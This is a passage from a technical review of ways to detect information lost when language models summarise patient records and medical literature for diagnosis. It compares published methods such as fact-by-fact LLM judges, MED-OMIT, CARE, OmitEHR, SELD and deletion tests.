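If a model writes summaries in advance, experts can review them before they are used, which isn't possible while a patient waits. *RAD* (2025) describes a diagnostic system that has a short guideline prepared for each disease it covers (53 in one data set). Software uses the disease's name to search encyclopaedia articles, PubMed research, 45,000 clinical practice guidelines and medical textbooks. Qwen2.5-72B then condenses the best matches, partly because the full documents often exceed the diagnostic model's context window.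 The system did better than earlier ones on four data sets, but its design also changes how the model is trained, so the improvement may not come from the guidelines alone.

Specialists could read and correct 53 short guidelines, and a hospital could record which version each diagnosis relied on. But any error the specialists miss affects every patient with that disease, and someone has to update the guidelines as medicine changes. A guideline written for everyone may also omit the exception that applies to one patient.

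For medical literature, reviewed summaries seem the better default, with a search for each query about rare diseases or recent research. A patient's record changes too often for reviewed summaries, and the facts that matter depend on the question, so it makes more sense to summarise the record for each query and include pointers to the source. This division is an inference, because *RAD* doesn't compare the two approaches on the same answering model.

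Guidelines written in advance could also help with omissions that nobody suspects. *RAD* compares each patient with the guidelines for all the diseases it covers, so no one has to propose the right disease first. If a reviewed guideline for cardiac amyloidosis listed carpal tunnel surgery, software could search every breathless patient's full record for that surgery before the summariser runs, and pass the line from 2019 directly to the answering model.

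## Checking a summary against its source for omissions

Summarisers still omit information when given better instructions, so a system needs to check the summary against the source before passing it to the answering model, while software has both texts. Models are surprisingly bad at spotting omissions, so it is not enough to take the obvious approach of giving both texts to another model and asking whether anything is missing.

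### Why asking "is anything missing?" works badly

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a very simple form of finding omissions. The researchers gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes, and the input averaged only 5,000 tokens. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached an average F1 score of 71%. When the researchers inserted stray lines into poems and code instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored at least 86%, on average about 57 points higher than the same models scored for finding omissions.

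These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably score higher. The suspected cause is the attention mechanism in most language models, which works by matching against pieces of the input. A removed line leaves no piece to match. When Fu and colleagues marked each gap with a placeholder, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This supports the explanation, although a placeholder also shows the model where to look. A checker can't use placeholders, because inserting them requires knowing where the gaps are.

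Clinical summaries are harder to check than poems with missing lines, because they reword the source and the checker also has to judge salience.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026), Fox and colleagues tested LLM judges on clinical notes, each with a transcript of a doctor-patient consultation as its source. They built 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs the copy lacked a fact from the transcript, and in 202 it had something added or altered.

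Building the pairs was difficult. The team first checked 98 reference notes from existing collections, and every one differed from its transcript in at least one material way, so they listed the facts in each transcript and corrected the notes to match. Notes also state the same fact in more than one place, which makes it hard to remove. Of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact, only 71 passed a check by a panel of models.

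The researchers measured how often the judge scored the flawed note in each pair lower than the other, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Eight versions of the judge reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The versions differed in whether the prompt asked about completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score out of ten, and whether it answered once or eight times.

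In practice, a checker has only one summary to assess and no complete summary to compare it with. Tested this way, the version that was best at ranking pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two versions that gave a yes/no verdict on completeness flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also about 32% of the complete ones.

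Changing the prompt helped only a little. One judge, which the team uses in its production system, had a line in its prompt stating that omissions were not errors, and deleting that line did not improve detection. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, but the judge still flagged 12.1% of complete notes. The team also used software to search for better prompts, but the gains disappeared on new consultations.

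A judge's performance depends partly on the model it uses. All eight versions ran on one GPT model without extended reasoning. When Fox and colleagues ran two of them on a Gemini model, one detected about 20% of the omissions, with false alarms between 0.9% and 3.6%. Both were still much better at detecting added or altered content than omissions. Physicians may not share this imbalance. In an earlier study that the team cites, physicians reviewing drafted messages caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and other errors.

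### Checking one fact at a time

Fox and colleagues got better results by replacing the open question with many narrow ones. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts, then grades the rest by severity.
3. A judge decides whether each fact is fully present in the note, partly present or absent.
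4. Software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

The pipeline detected 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A second method does much the same in a single call. Its prompt, found by the automated search, tells the model to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. Once the model had enough room to reason, this method detected 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

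The single call costs about 5 cents a note and the pipeline about 45 cents. However, the pipeline identifies the missing fact, which is necessary for adding it back to the summary, while the single call returns only a score.

Giving a separate verdict on each fact helped more than supplying the list of facts. On consultations that the search had not used, an ordinary judge scored 0.57 on omissions, and giving it the list raised this to 0.63. A simpler pipeline that returned a verdict for each fact scored 0.79. This pipeline resembles how the team built the test, which may have favoured it. But another fact-by-fact method, with its own prompts, scored 0.80 on the same pairs, so the resemblance probably doesn't explain most of the gain.

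How the software combines the verdicts also matters. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, so an average barely separates the two. With a threshold on the average, the pipeline detected 7.6% of the omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. With the rule about critical facts, it detected 20.6% from the same verdicts at the same false-alarm rate.

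Both methods still miss most omissions. They do worst when a note loses its main statement of a fact but still contains the fact elsewhere, usually under another heading. The pipeline caught none of the 57 such cases, and the single call caught four. These misses matter less for a summarisation step, because an answering model that reads the whole summary still receives the fact. When the fact was missing from the note entirely, the single call detected 53.3% of the omissions.

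These rates did not hold for notes from commercial products. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those that an earlier review had cleared. The single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier review missed. After the team reset the single call's threshold, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission, at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. A hospital would therefore have to set the threshold using its own summaries. It would also need a separate check for invented content, since a summary can contain every listed fact and still add false ones.

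A consultation transcript is short, and most of it concerns the patient's current problem. The study does not test charts. A chart of 400 notes could yield thousands of facts, most of which do not belong in a summary, so the result would depend much more on grading importance correctly.

### Completeness ratings

In many evaluations, a clinician or a model rates a summary's completeness on a scale. Mehri and colleagues, for example, used scores from 1 to 5. A rating is quick to collect, but it doesn't show which facts are missing and may barely change when the summary omits one.

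Asking a model to rate a summary, like asking it other open questions, works poorly for finding omissions. In tests by Fox and colleagues, G-Eval, a method in which a model scores several named qualities, reached 0.57 on omissions and 0.89 on added or altered content. A judge model that first wrote its own checklist of about 25 items did slightly better on omissions, at 0.65, but it also flagged half of the notes that had nothing missing.

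Clinicians' ratings of a summary are more useful if the raters have the source and list each missing fact. The ratings can show whether the summary is acceptable overall, and the list shows what to fix.

### Weighting a fact by its effect on the diagnosis

Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, weight each missing fact by its importance to a simulated list of diagnoses. Their sources are also doctor-patient conversations, cut short before the examination and the diagnosis. GPT-4 lists the facts in the conversation and, separately, up to ten possible diagnoses. It then identifies the facts missing from the summary and grades each as critical (1), important (0.5) or other (0.1).

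These grades tend to favour the most likely diagnoses, so the method adds a uniqueness score. For each possible diagnosis, GPT-4 collects the facts for and against it, then groups those that point to the same process in the body. A fact's uniqueness is 1 divided by the number of facts in its group. If fever, chills and headache all point to inflammation, each scores 1/3, because the other two remain if one is left out. If eating iceberg lettuce is the only fact that suggests a *Listeria* infection, it scores 1.

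A missing fact counts at the highest of its scores, and the total for the summary is

Σ max(importance, uniqueness₁, …, uniquenessₖ),

where the sum covers every omitted fact and *k* is the number of groups that contain it. A higher total means a worse summary.

In the paper's example, the summary for a 49-year-old woman with fatigue and dizziness leaves out five facts. Her low haemoglobin scores 1, her slightly reduced heart function scores 0.5, and a trip to Vermont and two other facts score 0.1 each, for a total of 1.8. Schumacher and colleagues point out that the trip might be critical if the doctor suspected Lyme disease.

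The same problem could affect the man with breathlessness. The line about his wrists may be the only fact that suggests cardiac amyloidosis, in which case its uniqueness score would be 1 if the model included amyloidosis among its ten diagnoses. If the model leaves it out, the line may support none of the listed diagnoses and score only 0.1.

Three doctors reviewed 330 of GPT-4's judgements. They agreed with 80% of its decisions about whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of its importance grades. The second figure is probably too high, because the doctors saw GPT-4's grade and only had to change it if they disagreed.

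Schumacher and colleagues also tested ROUGE and BERTScore, two standard measures that compare a summary with one written by a person. Neither correlated significantly with the omissions in GPT-4's summaries, so a good score on either is not evidence that a summary kept the important facts.

### What CARE's calibration guarantees

A checker that scores importance and coverage needs thresholds to decide which sentences to report. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) chooses them with a statistical procedure. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, scores each source sentence five times for importance and five times for coverage by the summary. The system shows a sentence to a reviewer if its average importance is at least τ and its average non-coverage is at least γ.

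Setting τ and γ requires labelled examples. GPT-5, a larger model, labels each source sentence as important or not, using a human-written summary as a guide, and as covered or not. A sentence that is important and not covered counts as a true omission. The loss for one document is

loss = true omissions not surfaced / all true omissions,

or zero if the document has none. The software goes through pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the lowest. For each pair, it tests whether the examples are strong enough evidence that the average loss is no more than a chosen limit, which is 15% in the main experiments. It stops at the first pair that fails. Of the pairs that passed, it uses the one that surfaces the fewest sentences.

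The guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the average loss on documents of the same kind will be at most 15%. This takes at least 19 labelled documents because, even if the checker misses nothing in *n* documents, the test can't reach 95% confidence until 0.85ⁿ falls below 0.05. With only 19, the system would surface much more text than necessary, and 50 to 100 work considerably better.

Like average accuracy, the average loss can hide failures on a rare disease. If the checker misses every omission for the 2% of patients with cardiac amyloidosis, but only 10% of the omissions for everyone else, the average loss is

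0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 11.8%,

which is within the limit.

The guarantee doesn't cover individual documents either. In a set of hospital discharge records, the average loss was 9.1%, but 93.6% of the documents had at least one true omission that the system did not flag. The loss weights all omissions equally, so missing a penicillin allergy adds no more to it than missing a minor symptom.

The guarantee also depends on how GPT-5 defines an omission. Two clinicians labelled 15 of the doctor-patient conversations. The loss on these was 3.3% by GPT-5's labels, 6.7% by one clinician's and 21.0% by the other's. The sample is tiny, but it shows how much the result depends on who decides what is important. A hospital could calibrate the system on its own clinicians' labels, but would have to recalibrate it when its patients, notes or summariser changed.

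Meeting the limit can require reading much of the source. CARE surfaced 29% of the sentences in the conversations but 66% of those in the discharge records, or about 236 of 358. If software added all 236 to the summary, the compression ratio could be no higher than about 1.5, assuming sentences of similar length, and the system might as well use the full text.

Three clinicians, all co-authors, tried an earlier version of CARE in 75 reviews. They highlighted 50.4% of the true omissions without it, while they and the software together found 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. The clinicians' own share rose to 60.3% with CARE, but that increase could be due to chance. Editing reduced omissions by about the same amount with and without CARE, according to GPT-5. The flags brought more omissions to the clinicians' attention, but there is no clear evidence that they improved the final summaries.

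### Learning importance from clinicians' summaries

Most of CARE's cost comes from scoring the importance of every sentence, and checking one long discharge record costs about 87 cents. OmitEHR, which Lin and colleagues released in November 2026, does this part with a small model trained on summaries that clinicians had already written. It works as follows:

1. **Label past admissions.** GPT-5-mini labels each sentence in the notes as absent from the clinician's account of the hospital stay, indirectly reflected in it or directly stated. Labelling 5,000 admissions cost $678.
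2. **Train the small model.** The model learns to predict whether a clinician's account would reflect a sentence. It uses the wording, the type of note, the section heading, the position in the record, the number of repetitions and the surrounding sentences.
3. **Rank the new record.** The model scores every sentence in a new patient's notes, and the software keeps the 100 highest after removing exact duplicates.
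4. **Check coverage.** A language model decides whether the summary covers each of the 100.
5. **Report the rest.** The software lists the uncovered sentences as possible omissions, with the highest-scoring first.

The whole check takes 17.7 seconds and costs 3 cents with GPT-5-mini in step 4, or 19.5 seconds and 13 cents with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Having a language model score every sentence instead costs about six times as much, and that cost rises as the record grows, whereas OmitEHR always checks 100 sentences.

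In the review of 25 admissions, clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary with OmitEHR and 3.3 with the full language-model pipeline. The pipeline scores importance much as CARE does, but is a different method. OmitEHR and the pipeline did about equally well on their first suggestion, which at least one clinician confirmed in 48% of cases for OmitEHR and 52% for the pipeline. OmitEHR did better on lower-ranked suggestions.

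OmitEHR found about 25 uncovered sentences per summary. At roughly 25 tokens each, all of them together would add only about 600 tokens to the summary. Some would be clutter, but a summarisation step could accommodate them much more easily than CARE's 236 sentences.

On average, the top 100 sentences contained only 52% of the sentences whose content clinicians had reflected directly or indirectly. Much of this shortfall comes from the 100-sentence limit, since the average test admission had about 219 such sentences. Keeping 400 would raise the share to 92%, and the check would still cost only about 11 cents with GPT-5-mini. When Lin and colleagues trained the model to find only directly stated content, its top 100 contained 78.5% of that content.

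The more serious problem is that OmitEHR treats a fact as important if clinicians usually include it, and a longer list would not fix this. Suppose 35 of the 3,500 training admissions mention carpal tunnel surgery, and clinicians included it in their accounts of two of those 35. A model that learned this pattern would give the line about the man's wrists a probability of roughly 6%. The average across all sentences is about 37%, so the line would probably rank far below the top 100. The system would then never check whether the summary contained it.

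The model could do better if it learned that wrist surgery matters when a patient also has thickened heart walls. But it would need enough examples of that combination, and a rare disease provides few. Clinicians also wrote the accounts in the training data at discharge, when they usually had more information about the diagnosis than a system has at the start of a case.

OmitEHR could also reproduce clinicians' omissions. If clinicians often leave out symptoms that mainly affect women, such as the premenstrual disorder in the San Diego test, the model will learn to rank those symptoms low. A summariser trained on similar notes may rank them low too, and the checker would then miss the omissions that the summariser tends to make. Repetition in the notes seems to be less of a danger, because the number of times a sentence appeared was almost useless for predicting whether clinicians had included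 it.

The published tests don't measure how often OmitEHR misses rare findings, because nobody searched the full notes for omissions it had overlooked. On a separate set of 300 sentences labelled by clinicians, OmitEHR ranked importance no better than GPT-5-mini. Its advantage on the larger test may therefore come partly from training on GPT-5-mini's labels.

A hospital could test this weakness with past patients whose diagnosis depended on one unusual finding. It would locate the sentence reporting that finding in each record, run the ranking, and count how often the sentence reached the top 100. Until someone does this, OmitEHR is better suited to catching ordinary omissions than to protecting rare findings, and any system using it still needs an always-keep list with its own search.

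### One check by hand

One example is the short summary of the 74-year-old man that the weak instruction produced: "The patient has heart failure with thickened heart walls and a raised troponin. He takes apixaban and is allergic to penicillin."

The checker lists the facts in the source and grades their importance before reading the summary, so that the summary can't influence the grades. The grades need written criteria. Fox and colleagues found that two models grading the same details without criteria agreed barely more often than chance, and that agreement was much better with a written rubric.

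The table uses the three weights from *MED-OMIT*. A fact that the summary only partly covers gets half its weight, although *MED-OMIT* would count it as missing.

| Fact in the source | Weight | In the summary? | Weight covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily | 1 | Partly (no dose) | 0.5 |
| Allergy list includes penicillin | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Took amoxicillin in 2021 without a reaction | 0.5 | No | 0 |
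| Heart walls 15 mm thick | 1 | Partly (no measurement) | 0.5 |
| "Infiltrative disease cannot be excluded" | 1 | No | 0 |
| Troponin 62 ng/L, no cause given | 0.5 | Partly (no value) | 0.25 |
| Carpal tunnel surgery on both wrists, 2019 | 1 | No | 0 |
| No chest pain | 0.5 | No | 0 |
| 180 blood pressure readings | 0.1 | No | 0 |
| Total | 6.6 | | 2.25 |

The weighted recall is the weight covered divided by the total weight:

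2.25 / 6.6 ≈ 34%.

The longer summary from the rewritten instruction covers everything except the blood pressure readings, so it scores 6.5 / 6.6 ≈ 98%.

If the longer summary had also lost the line about the wrists, its score would be 5.5 / 6.6 ≈ 83%, which looks acceptable even though the summary lacks the best clue to the diagnosis. A longer list of facts would make the loss even harder to see in the score. The checker should therefore name every missing critical fact and fail the summary if there are any, whatever the score.

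The result also depends on the grader recognising that the wrist surgery matters. If the grader did not connect it with heart disease and gave it a weight of 0.1, the total weight would fall to 5.7. The summary without the surgery would then score 5.5 / 5.7 ≈ 96% and pass. As a precaution, a second person or model could grade the list after considering less likely causes of the man's symptoms.

### Checking summaries of medical literature

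CARE is the only one of these methods whose developers tested it on medical literature. On biomedical research articles, it kept the average loss to 7.4% but surfaced 72% of the source sentences. A prompt written specifically for scientific articles reduced the share surfaced only to 65%.

The test also defined importance in a way that doesn't suit diagnosis. GPT-5 judged each sentence using the article's abstract as a guide, so a sentence counted as important if it belonged in an abstract. The specialised prompt even classed "granular numbers" as not relevant, though for a patient with kidney disease, one of those numbers might be the reduced dose that makes a drug safe.

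Fact-by-fact checking should transfer best to papers, although Fox and colleagues did not test it on them. A model could list the facts in each retrieved passage that bear on the query and the patient's findings, including who took part in the study, the dose, the size of the effect and any exceptions. It could then check the summary for each fact. Experts wrote similar lists of "must-have statements" for Kim and colleagues, which could serve as an answer key for a first test.

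*MED-OMIT*'s uniqueness score might also be useful here. If only one retrieved paper mentions that carpal tunnel syndrome can precede cardiac amyloidosis, that sentence should count for more than the tenth description of ordinary heart failure. Nobody appears to have tried this on published literature, and the score would still depend on amyloidosis being on the list of diagnoses.

OmitEHR would be the hardest to adapt. Lin and colleagues suggest that their approach could work for any kind of summary that clinicians have written in large numbers. Hospitals have decades of discharge summaries, but few have thousands of short literature summaries that doctors wrote to answer questions about particular patients. Training on abstracts instead would teach the model to ignore much the same details as CARE's labels did.

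A literature checker should compare the summary with all the retrieved papers together. If three papers report the same drug interaction and the summary mentions it once, a checker that treats each paper separately might wrongly report two omissions. The checker must still account for differences between studies, so it should flag a summary that gives the adult dose from one paper but omits the lower dose for kidney disease from another.

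## Detecting lost evidence from the answering model's behaviour

A system can also look for lost evidence by comparing how the answering model behaves with the full text and with the summary. In the simplest check, the model answers the same question from each, and the summary passes if the answers agree. This catches losses that change the answer but misses silent evidence loss, in which the summary omits the evidence supporting the answer but the answer stays the same.

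If a patient's notes list apixaban 5 mg twice daily but the summary mentions only apixaban, the model will probably still answer a question about the dose with 5 mg twice daily, because that is the usual dose for atrial fibrillation. This matches the answer from the full notes, so the check passes. For a frail patient who takes 2.5 mg, the same omission could lead the model to double the dose. A hospital that tried the check only on typical patients would not discover the omission.

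Lei and Liu found that answers often stay the same despite such losses in general question answering. When they deleted a key sentence and, separately, an unimportant one of equal length, the answer stayed the same both times in 63–78% of pairs. On another set of questions, 18–22% of correct answers did not change when the models read a version of the text that could not support them. Agreement across versions of the text is also weak evidence that an answer is correct. When the answers matched for the full text, the unanswerable version and a control of the same length, only 15–29% were correct.

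Memory explains only some of the unchanged answers. In 751 cases with an unchanged answer, the deletion had removed the only mention of the answer or of a name needed to reach it. The models could answer correctly without any text in only 87 of these cases. In the rest, they may have used clues elsewhere in the text or repeated the same guess. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sufficient Context* that a model has a 50% chance of guessing a yes/no answer correctly.

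### Empty citations and later readers

A model can cite a source that it did not use to produce its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalisation, where the model produces an answer first and then searches the documents for support. *Cited but Unused* (2026) defines a citation as correct if the passage supports the claim, and as faithful only if the passage also influenced it.

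Summarising makes this harder to notice. If the apixaban summary includes a pointer to the original note, the model can answer "5 mg twice daily" and cite the note. A reviewer who opens the note will find the dose and accept the citation, although the model never read the note.

The missing text may also matter to another model. In Lei and Liu's tests, deleting a key sentence sometimes left one model's answer unchanged but altered another's. In six of ten model pairings, this happened more often than with the control deletion, although accuracy clearly fell in only one. If a hospital stores summaries and later replaces its answering model, omissions that did not affect the old model's answers could therefore affect the new one's. Omissions can also start to matter when the question changes, since a summary without the apixaban dose may be good enough for today's diagnosis but unsafe for planning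 an operation next week.

### How SELD works

Before writing the first token of its answer, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. SELD uses the probabilities of the answers that the model does not give. Lei and Liu compare a silent loss, in which the answer stays the same but the probabilities shift, to an election in which the same candidate wins with different vote counts.

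A loss counts as silent if the model's complete answer stays the same, whether or not that answer is correct. The shortened text may still be enough to answer the question, because the labels in the data mark evidence that supports the answer but is not always necessary.

Let *o* be the list of log-probabilities for all tokens after the model reads the full text, and *x* the list after it reads the shortened text. Subtracting each list's mean (centring) gives *o′* and *x′*. The score is

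SELD = 1 − Σ *x′ᵢo′ᵢ* / (√Σ *x′ᵢ*² × √Σ *o′ᵢ*²).

The division removes differences in scale, so a uniform change in confidence does not affect the score. The score is 1 minus the ordinary correlation between the two lists and is zero when the pattern of preferences is unchanged.

The table shows raw scores for the 74-year-old man with heart failure, using an invented vocabulary of three tokens, with the resulting probabilities in brackets. Log-probabilities would give the same SELD score, because they differ from raw scores only by a constant that centring removes.

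| Possible cause | Full text | Wrist surgery deleted | One blood pressure reading deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 4 (73%) | 4 (87%) | 5 (88%) |
| Amyloidosis | 3 (27%) | 0 (2%) | 3 (12%) |
| Valve disease | −1 (0.5%) | 2 (12%) | −2 (0.1%) |

Hypertension wins every time, so an answer check passes both deletions. The probability of that answer also rises by about the same amount in both cases, so it can't tell them apart. Each column has a mean of 2, and centring gives (2, 1, −3), (2, −2, 0) and (3, 1, −4). The scores are

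- Wrist surgery deleted: 1 − (4 − 2 + 0) / √(14 × 8) ≈ 0.81
- Blood pressure reading deleted: 1 − (6 + 1 + 12) / √(14 × 26) ≈ 0.004

### What the tests of SELD measured

Deleting any text can change a model's scores, so Lei and Liu paired each deletion with a control. They removed a sentence that annotators had marked as supporting evidence and, as the control, a different sentence from the same paragraph with the same number of tokens. A check passed if it gave the evidence deletion the higher score, and guessing would pass half the time. The main test used 2,414 general-knowledge questions and four open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

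The second column below gives the pass rates for pairs in which the answer did not change. The third column gives the AUROC, from a separate test, for distinguishing compressed texts that made the model lose its correct answer from those that did not. Jensen–Shannon divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and depends mainly on the most likely tokens.

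| Check | Evidence deletion scored higher | Lost answer detected (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer agreement | 50.0% | 0.97–0.98 |
| Likelihood of the original answer | 53.9% | 0.81–0.84 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 70.3% | 0.81–0.83 |
| SELD | 82.7% | 0.72–0.79 |

SELD was the best check for silent losses and the worst for lost answers, so it makes sense to use it with answer agreement. Its pass rate barely changed when Lei and Liu ignored the 1,000 most likely tokens, which means the missing evidence can be detected even in answers the model would almost never give.

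They also edited texts that LLMLingua-2, the word-deleting compressor, had already halved. SELD gave the removal of supporting words a higher score than a matched control in 83.2% of all cases, and in 77.6% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. For Provence, which selects sentences, the overall figure was 73.3%, but too few answers stayed the same to support a claim about silent loss.

The 82.7% comes from a test that always pairs a harmful deletion with a harmless deletion of the same text. A hospital has a single summary and no matched control, so the figure doesn't measure the share of silent losses that an alarm would catch. When Lei and Liu ranked ordinary compressed texts by how much evidence each had kept, SELD did no better than Jensen–Shannon divergence, and both were close to chance. The scores also have no obvious threshold. In one real pair with an unchanged answer, SELD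 was 0.0034 for the evidence deletion and 0.0009 for the control.

### Obstacles to using SELD on patient records

Lei and Liu did not test clinical text. They also prompted the model to give only the answer, and SELD uses only the scores for the answer's first token. If a clinical model began with "The most likely diagnosis is", those scores would reveal little about the diagnosis, so the check would need a separate prompt for just the name of the disease.

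SELD needs scores for the whole vocabulary, which a hospital can get from an open model running on its own computers but usually not from a closed commercial one. A version limited to the ten most likely tokens still passed 73.2% of the pairs with unchanged answers. This version might help where a provider returns only a few scores, but the comparison needs scores for the same tokens under both texts.

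A harder limit is that SELD requires the model to read the full text once for comparison. This is possible if the evidence fits in the context window and the hospital shortened it to reduce noise or cost, though the extra reading uses up some of the saving. It is most worthwhile for a summary that will serve many questions. If the record is seven times the size of the window, there is no full-text result to compare with, so SELD cannot be used when compression is unavoidable.

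A hospital could compare each document with its own summary, but this would miss evidence that matters only in combination, such as wrist surgery in one note and thickened heart walls in another. It could also run the check on an open model with a longer context window, but that model may react differently from the answering model. No published study appears to have tested either workaround.

### Is the summary sufficient to answer?

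A sufficiency test needs only the question and the summary, so it still works when the full record is too long to read. Joren and colleagues call a text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, agreed with human sufficiency labels on 93% of 115 general-knowledge cases.

This definition works poorly for diagnosis. A summary that describes years of high blood pressure supports a plausible explanation for the man's heart failure, so it would pass even if it omitted his wrist surgery. For a smaller model, Joren and colleagues split long texts into 1,600-token pieces and accepted the whole text if any piece was sufficient. A diagnosis that depends on several notes could fail that test even when the text includes all of them.

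Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, measure sufficiency by how often a particular model reaches the correct answer from the evidence. They gave models different parts of each clinical case and sampled ten answers for each combination. They then trained the model to predict its own success rate before answering. Its confidence is

P(answer now) / [P(answer now) + P(seek more information)].

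One case was a two-day-old boy with Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. An X-ray showed a blockage, but only the biopsy could confirm the cause.

| Evidence shown | Correct answers out of 10 | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2 | 96% | 50% |
| History and examination | 4 | 99% | 47% |
| History and X-ray | 4 | 99% | 51% |
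| History, X-ray and biopsy | 10 | 100% | 97% |

Before training, the model's confidence was almost useless as a warning. After training, a summary that omitted the biopsy would probably have triggered a search for more evidence. Training requires cases with known diagnoses. The study used whole sections of a case as evidence, so it is unknown how well the method works on summaries. The confidence estimate can also come from a separate model. A 27-billion-parameter model learned to predict the success of the larger Kimi K2.6 about as well as Kimi predicted its own, so a hospital might be able to train an open model to predict a closed model's success.

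Giving the answering model the option to decline is less reliable. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) removed the patient's description from 100 medical exam questions and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question." Four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, still chose a medical answer 10–20% of the time. Longer records may make gaps harder to recognise. In *ClinTraceBench*, four models answered 9–30% of questions about unstated facts when they had the full record, and 1–12% when they had only the last visit.

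A summary that makes a detail vague can be worse than one that omits it, because the model may guess instead of declining to answer. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) asked three small models which disease a drug treats or should not be used in. The models declined to answer 17.4 percentage points less often when the exact disease was replaced with its broader family, such as "hyperlipidemia" for "familial hyperlipidemia", than when the sentence was deleted. When passages named only the family, 45–59% of the answers the models gave were correct. A summary that shortens "cardiac amyloidosis" to "heart muscle disease" could encourage the same kind of guess.

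### Deleting one decisive finding

Medical training teaches doctors to ask how a diagnosis would change if a key finding were absent, as *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) notes. A deletion test applies the same check to a model by removing the finding and rerunning the case.

Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (*CLExEval*, 2026) had clinicians rank the most important clues in 40 rare cases and remove or generalise them in stages. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 95.0% with the full case to 32.5% at the last stage, but its explanations remained fluent. The full case could include the name of the diagnosis, so the loss of clinical clues does not explain the whole fall. The model also got some cases right only after clues had been removed or generalised, so a correct answer from a summary does not prove that the summary kept everything.

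A model's diagnosis can stay the same after evidence is lost because the remaining evidence is enough to support it. In *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (2026), removing the hallmark symptom from an invented description of psoriasis cut the model's probability for the disease from over 99.99% to 0.12%. For asthma and malaria, no single deletion changed the probability by more than 0.02 percentage points.

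The diagnosis can also stay the same while the model's preference for it weakens. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) measured the gap in score between a diagnosis and its closest rival. Removing a family history of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, greatly narrowed the gap in two models but changed the first choice in only one. Deleting findings one at a time missed all 11 faulty uses of evidence that reviewers had confirmed, because these involved combinations of findings. Deleting pairs as well revealed four of them.

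Testers need to check whether the question can still be answered after the deletion. When Afrasyab automatically cut the second half of patients' messages, 14 of 33 shortened prompts could still be answered. In a hospital record, the tester has to remove every copy of the finding, including indirect mentions. Removing "no chest pain" leaves the symptom unknown, which is different from stating that the patient has chest pain.

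To test a summariser, a hospital can prepare two copies of a past patient's record, one with the decisive finding and one without, and summarise both. These are invented results for the 74-year-old man, with ten runs in each cell:

| Text given to the answering model | Amyloidosis ranked first, surgery in the record | Amyloidosis ranked first, surgery deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 8 | 1 |
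| Summary | 2 | 1 |

The surgery changes seven diagnoses when the model reads the full record but only one when it reads the summary, so most of its effect is lost in summarisation. If the full-record diagnoses had barely changed either, we could not have used the test to judge the summariser, because the model would not have been relying on the surgery.

The test can still work without the first row when the record is too long for the answering model's context window. If the two summaries lead to the same diagnoses, the tester can put the line about the surgery back into the summary, as when tracing a lost diagnosis, to see whether the model would have used it.

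Replacing a value detects lost evidence better than deleting it when the value has a common default, as doses do. *Cited but Unused* changes a value throughout the retrieved passages and checks whether the model reports the new one. A hospital could change apixaban 5 mg to 2.5 mg in a test copy of the record and summarise it again. If the model still answers 5 mg, either the summariser dropped the dose or the model ignored it, and reading the summary will show which.

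### One patient or a whole system

Deletion tests work best on past patients, because someone has to know which finding was decisive. For a new patient, the system can delete the summary's lines one at a time to see which ones the diagnosis depends on, and a doctor can check those lines against the source. This method can't test the effect of a finding that the summary has already left out.

| Test | What it can show about one patient | What it can show about a system |
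|---|---|---|
| Answer agreement | A change that persists over repeated runs is a warning, but agreement proves little | How often summarising changes the answer in the kinds of case tested |
| SELD | Which of two equally long edits of the same text more likely removed evidence | Whether an open model reacts to the loss of known evidence when its answer stays the same |
| Sufficiency | Whether the summary leaves the question open, but not whether missing evidence would point to another disease | How much summarising lowers the expected success rate, if the test has been calibrated on similar cases |
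| Deletion | Which lines of the summary the diagnosis depends on | How often known decisive findings reach the answering model and affect its diagnosis |

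## Approving the step for clinical use and monitoring it

Anyone approving a summarisation step has few published evaluations to rely on. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, reviewed 157 studies of health care RAG systems from January 2024 to May 2026. Only 47 (29.9%) tested retrieval separately from the final answer, and 116 (73.9%) did not check whether the retrieved evidence supported the answer. Forty-five (28.7%) formally evaluated safety, and about half of those used a broad rating of safety or harm.

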